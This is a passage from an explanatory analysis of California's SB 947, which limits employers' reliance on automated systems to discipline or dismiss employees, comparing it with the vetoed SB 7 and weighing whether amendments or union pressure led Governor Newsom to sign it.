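SB 947 also sets no minimum time for the check and doesn't require the reviewer to be trained or independent. Training might not help much, but independence probably would, since the manager who proposed the dismissal has already formed a view, quite possibly from the score.

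Even an excellent review of one file can't show whether a system is biased against a group, and SB 947 doesn't require employers to compare results across the workforce. Employees would have to rely on disparate impact claims under FEHA.

Human review will probably work best on simple facts. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on AI less when tasks were easy, and deciding whether someone arrived at 8:00 or 8:20 is easy if the records are sound. Deciding whether a bank teller is likely to steal is much harder, and a reviewer has little to check such a prediction against. The reviewer may therefore defer to the software most when its output is least reliable.

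## Why did the Governor veto the 2025 bill and sign the 2026 ones?

Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025 because he thought it required too many notices and restricted customer ratings too tightly, and because he wanted to see how the state's new privacy regulations worked before adding a statute. SB 947 dropped the advance notices and the limit on ratings. But when he signed it, businesses still didn't have to comply with the privacy regulations on automated decisions, so changes to the bill can't fully explain his decision. Between the veto and the signing, unions had warned him that AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president.

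### What would SB 7 have required?

McNerney introduced SB 7 in December 2024. Its coauthors, Isaac Bryan and Sade Elhawary, also wrote AB 1883 and AB 1331. The final text of *Senate Bill No. 7* (California Legislature, 2025) defined an automated decision system exactly as SB 947 does but covered many more decisions, including hiring, promotion, pay, schedules, performance evaluations and work assignments.

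For most of these decisions, the employer's main duty was to give notice. It would have had to write to every worker the system would foreseeably affect, at least 30 days before first using it. For tools already in use, the deadline was 1 April 2026, and new workers would have received the notice within 30 days of being hired. The notice had to explain:

- which kinds of decisions the system might affect
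- what kinds of data it used, and how the employer would collect them
- any factors known to affect the output disproportionately
- who created the system
- any quotas it set or measured, and the penalties for missing them

The notice also had to describe workers' right to correct their data, although nothing else in the final text gave them that right.

Job applicants would have received much less. An employer that used a system to fill a position would have had to tell applicants so, but an automatic reply or a line in the job posting would have been enough. The retailer in the earlier example could have complied with one sentence, without explaining its 220 rejections or having anyone check them. SB 7 would therefore have done far less for applicants than AB 1018.

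The bill also required employers to keep an up-to-date list of "all ADS currently in use." Read literally, that included systems unrelated to employment, so a bank would have had to list its loan-scoring software. Employers didn't have to publish the list or show it to workers.

SB 7's rules on discipline and dismissal were similar to SB 947's. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on a system. If they relied primarily on its output, a human would have had to review that output along with other relevant information, "if any." But an employer could still have acted on an output that the reviewer doubted. The bill would have protected independent contractors as well as employees. A delivery driver who lost access to an app mainly because of a score would have been entitled to human review, a notice and a copy of up to 12 months of data.

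Only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors could have enforced SB 7. The final text contained no private right of action.

### What reasons did Newsom give for the veto?

In his veto message of 13 October 2025, Newsom wrote that he shared McNerney's concern about harm to workers, but that the bill didn't address the specific ways employers misused the technology (California State Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2025).

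His main complaint was that SB 7 "imposes unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools." This was partly true. A café whose software suggests shifts based on past sales would probably have had to send its staff a separate document covering every item on the list above. But "any business" was an exaggeration, because the duty applied only to businesses that used such systems for decisions about workers or applicants.

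He also objected that SB 7 would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as a system's main input, which he called "a potentially valuable tool for rewarding high-performing employees." The rule would have applied to rewards as well as punishments, so a restaurant chain couldn't have used a program that awarded bonuses mainly on survey scores. It could still have combined the scores with other data or had a manager read the surveys. Newsom said legislation should address unfair uses of reviews instead of banning the practice altogether. SB 947 has no special rule on customer ratings, and it lets a reviewer use online reviews to corroborate a system's output.

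Newsom's third reason was that the California Privacy Protection Agency's forthcoming regulations partly covered automated discipline and dismissal. He wanted the state to "assess the efficacy of these regulations" before passing new laws. But when he signed SB 947, businesses still had three months before they had to comply with the agency's rules on automated decisions, so nobody could yet have judged how well those rules worked.

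In his veto message, Newsom didn't criticize the ban on sole reliance, the human review or the penalties. He mentioned independent contractors only to say that the privacy regulations would help them understand how companies used their data. Nothing in the message suggests that he wanted contractors removed from the bill.

Senators needed 27 of their 40 votes to override the Governor's veto. The Legislature let it stand, and the bill's history records it as sustained on 2 March 2026. By then McNerney had introduced SB 947.

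### How did SB 947 change between February and August 2026?

SB 947 reused much of SB 7's wording, which explains some of the oddities in the signed law. The garbled phrase "injunctive relief, including punitive damages" comes from SB 7, as does the word "deactivation," which SB 7 used throughout without defining.

In some ways the new bill was stricter than SB 7, which Newsom had vetoed. Unlike the final SB 7, early versions of the new bill let workers sue for damages, restricted the use of individual data to set pay, and barred employers from basing decisions on predictions of workers' behavior. McNerney also kept a limit on customer ratings, even though Newsom had singled it out in his veto message.

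Legislators then narrowed the bill in stages. In April, McNerney agreed to require the human check only when an employer relies primarily on AI. The California Chamber of Commerce was still objecting to the limit on customer ratings that month, and the signed text does not include that limit.

By the time the Senate passed the bill on 19 May, workers could no longer sue under it. Successive digests on CalMatters show that legislators had first clarified that the $500 penalty applied to each violation, whereas SB 7 had specified only a penalty of $500. By mid-June, legislators had also removed the restriction on using individual data to set pay.

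One later change made SB 947 stricter. Like SB 7, it at first protected employers who were complying with the requirements of any federal contract. Before August, legislators replaced this clause with the narrower exemption for aircraft, space and defense work.

The largest cuts came on 21 August, ten days before the session ended. That day's amendments dropped coverage of independent contractors, the ban on using predictions of workers' behavior and the duty to investigate independently. They also replaced the copy of 12 months of data with a description of the data, let the Labor Commissioner choose whether to enforce the law and delayed its start by six months. In return, employees gained the burden-of-proof clause.

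| | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947, June 2026 draft | SB 947, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | Yes, to workers and applicants | No | No |
| List of systems in use | Yes | No | No |
| Who is protected by the main duties | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Human check after primary reliance | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate and find outside evidence, as committee staff read it | Corroborate with the system's data or other evidence |
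| Ban on using predictions of behavior | No | Yes | No |
| Data available on request | Copy of 12 months of data | Copy of 12 months of data | Description of the data |
| Labor Commissioner's role | Must enforce | Must enforce | May enforce |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation | $500 per violation |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

The amendments of 21 August came after the bill had spent eight days on the suspense file, so cost might explain why the Labor Commissioner no longer has to take every case. Cost is a less convincing reason for dropping the ban on predictions, which banks and other employers had opposed. McNerney may also have been trying to avoid a second veto, but Newsom hadn't asked for most of these cuts in his message about SB 7.

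The signed law is much weaker than SB 7 for contractors, who get none of SB 7's main protections. For employees, the two are closer in strength. Under the signed law, a warehouse picker gets no warning that the employer is introducing a scoring system and can't demand the raw data after being dismissed. But the law also has two protections that SB 7 lacked. The employer can't use a score it can't corroborate, and it has to prove that it followed the rules if an official shows that it used the system.

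### The unions' nine bills

In February 2026, the month McNerney introduced SB 947, union leaders warned Newsom that his record on AI would affect their support for any presidential campaign. They were responding partly to his veto of SB 7. The warning came from the AFL-CIO (the largest US federation of unions), its California branch and union leaders in several other states, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story.

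The unions settled on nine AI bills. The sponsors included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Teamsters, the Communications Workers of America, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the California Nurses Association. In September, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler wrote to Newsom that the nine bills were "a floor to protect workers from the worst abuse of AI." Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom visited South Carolina that month, the first state due to vote in the 2028 Democratic primary.

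Newsom signed seven of the nine, including all four of the workplace laws. He also signed AB 1979, which keeps licensed professionals, not AI, in charge of patient care decisions.

He vetoed two bills on health care work:

- SB 903 would have prohibited replacing mental health workers with AI.
- AB 2575 would have protected health care workers from retaliation if they refused to follow an AI recommendation.

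The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026), a guide for therapists, noted that Newsom signed AB 1979 while rejecting SB 903. The overlap between the bills might have made the vetoes easier, since a separate right to refuse the AI's advice may seem less urgent if the law already gives nurses the final say. This is a guess about his reasoning, and the argument isn't very strong, because a nurse with the legal authority to overrule a program may still be afraid to use it if her employer can punish her.

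On 30 September, CalMatters reported in a headline that Newsom had given labor "only some" of what it demanded, because he hadn't yet announced his decisions on SB 903 and AB 2575. On 1 October, it changed "only some" to "most." Newsom had vetoed two union bills in the meantime, but CalMatters presumably made the change because he had signed seven of the nine overall.

### What did Newsom say when he signed the four laws?

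In his statement on the whole package, included in the release reprinted as *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), Newsom said that AI "should expand opportunity – not come at the expense of workers and families" and that California was "putting people at the center." This general aim fits all four laws, but it would have fit SB 7 equally well. The statement doesn't mention the veto or explain what had changed.

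The release described three of the workplace laws by what they do:

- **SB 947:** It stops employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss people. The description doesn't mention the duties that apply to primary reliance, which will probably matter more often.
- **SB 951:** It makes employers disclose when AI causes "a mass layoff, relocation or termination." In this context, termination means closing a site, not dismissing one employee.
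- **AB 1331:** It bans workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms. The law's exceptions for badges and for checks on entry and exit make this less absolute than it sounds.

In the release, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, mentions AB 1883 in a statement praising all four laws for ensuring human oversight and limiting surveillance. AB 1883's ban on reading emotions has little to do with Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 7, since SB 7 contained no such ban. Newsom also did not mention bathroom surveillance or layoff notices in his 2025 veto message.

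Newsom made one explicit political point, saying "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House" a day after Trump had hosted AI executives there. The release also announced an executive order declaring that artificial intelligence be called "Artificial Intelligence" in California, apparently a joke at Trump's expense.

Maxwell presented the signing as a way to antagonize Trump. That describes Newsom's tone fairly well, but it doesn't show that the White House event influenced his decision. The event took place on 29 September, and Newsom had to sign or veto the bills by the next day whatever Trump did.

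### Did the bill change, or did the politics?

The narrowing of SB 947 explains a good part of why Newsom signed it. His first two objections in 2025 were to provisions that the signed law doesn't contain. He had asked for a bill about specific misuses of the technology, and SB 947's main duties apply only to discipline and dismissal. The amendments also reduced employers' duties, so signing the bill was less likely to anger business than signing SB 7 would have been.

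His third objection is harder to reconcile with the signing. In 2025, he thought it was too early to legislate because the privacy regulations were still forthcoming. He could have used the same argument to veto SB 947 a year later. He may have decided that the regulations would leave too large a gap, since they don't cover public employers or most small companies, though he could have known that in 2025 too.

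This makes a political explanation more plausible. Johnson wrote that signing the labor bills might improve Newsom's odds in his expected run for president. The 2026 session was also the last regular session in which Newsom could sign bills, so if he had vetoed the successor to SB 7, he wouldn't have had another chance to satisfy the unions on it.

Even so, pleasing unions was probably not his only aim. He vetoed two of their nine AI bills, and earlier in September he had vetoed bills on pensions, working from home and the environment. The earlier vetoes "won points with the right but angered some unions," according to the summary of Walters's (2026) column, *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes*.

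Public opinion may also have mattered. The CalMatters story cited a Pew Research poll in which Americans gave fear of losing jobs as their most important reason for worrying about AI. In September Newsom had signed laws on data centers, children's use of technology and the monitoring of AI models, so SB 947 was part of a broader turn toward regulation. He had also approved AB 2148, which requires public school employees to be human, and AB 1609, which entitles customers to a human representative within 15 minutes of asking for one.

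Newsom most likely signed SB 947 because the amendments had made it acceptable to him and the unions' pressure had made a second veto harder. We can't tell from the public record how much each contributed, because the bill and the pressure both changed between October 2025 and September 2026. His decision would have been better evidence if he had received the June draft, which covered contractors and banned predictions.

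### How did unions and businesses react?

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory in a press release. It said that the bills created the strongest AI guardrails in the country, and that SB 947 prevented employers from using AI to discipline or fire people without human oversight and corroborating data. The second claim overstates the law, which requires a human check only when an employer relies primarily on AI for the decision.

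Gonzalez was more critical when she spoke to CalMatters. She said SB 947 "should be a stronger bill," though she defended its central idea that nobody should lose a job to an algorithm without human oversight. The story listed provisions removed from the bill, including a process for workers to appeal. She also called for more regulation of AI in health care, where Newsom had issued his two vetoes.

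Johnson reported that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, had trouble with software designed to score her empathy because she has a hoarse voice. Pillion was unhappy about the vetoes but called Newsom's decisions "a big win for us and a step in the right direction." Whether AB 1883 will help her depends on whether the software infers how she feels or scores only how she sounds.

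Shuler said the bills had become law despite "a massive corporate lobbying campaign." The campaign didn't defeat SB 947, but employers won most of the specific changes they had asked for.

Researchers and union leaders elsewhere treated the laws as a possible model. Annette Bernhardt, director of the technology and work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, called them "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" in an interview for Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026). She also said there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. That is too strong for California, where the Civil Rights Council's regulations already covered discrimination by automated tools and an earlier law restricted warehouse quotas. In the federation's press release, Chrissy Lynch, head of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, urged her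 own state to act. She and Gonzalez co-chair an AFL-CIO task force that coordinates state federations' work on AI.

The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The objection to penalties had weakened by September, since SB 947 no longer allowed workers to sue and SB 951 left Cal-WARN's existing penalties unchanged.

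The political benefit to Newsom is not yet certain. The AFL-CIO's national leadership decides whom it endorses, and its spokesperson Steve Smith told Johnson that it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.
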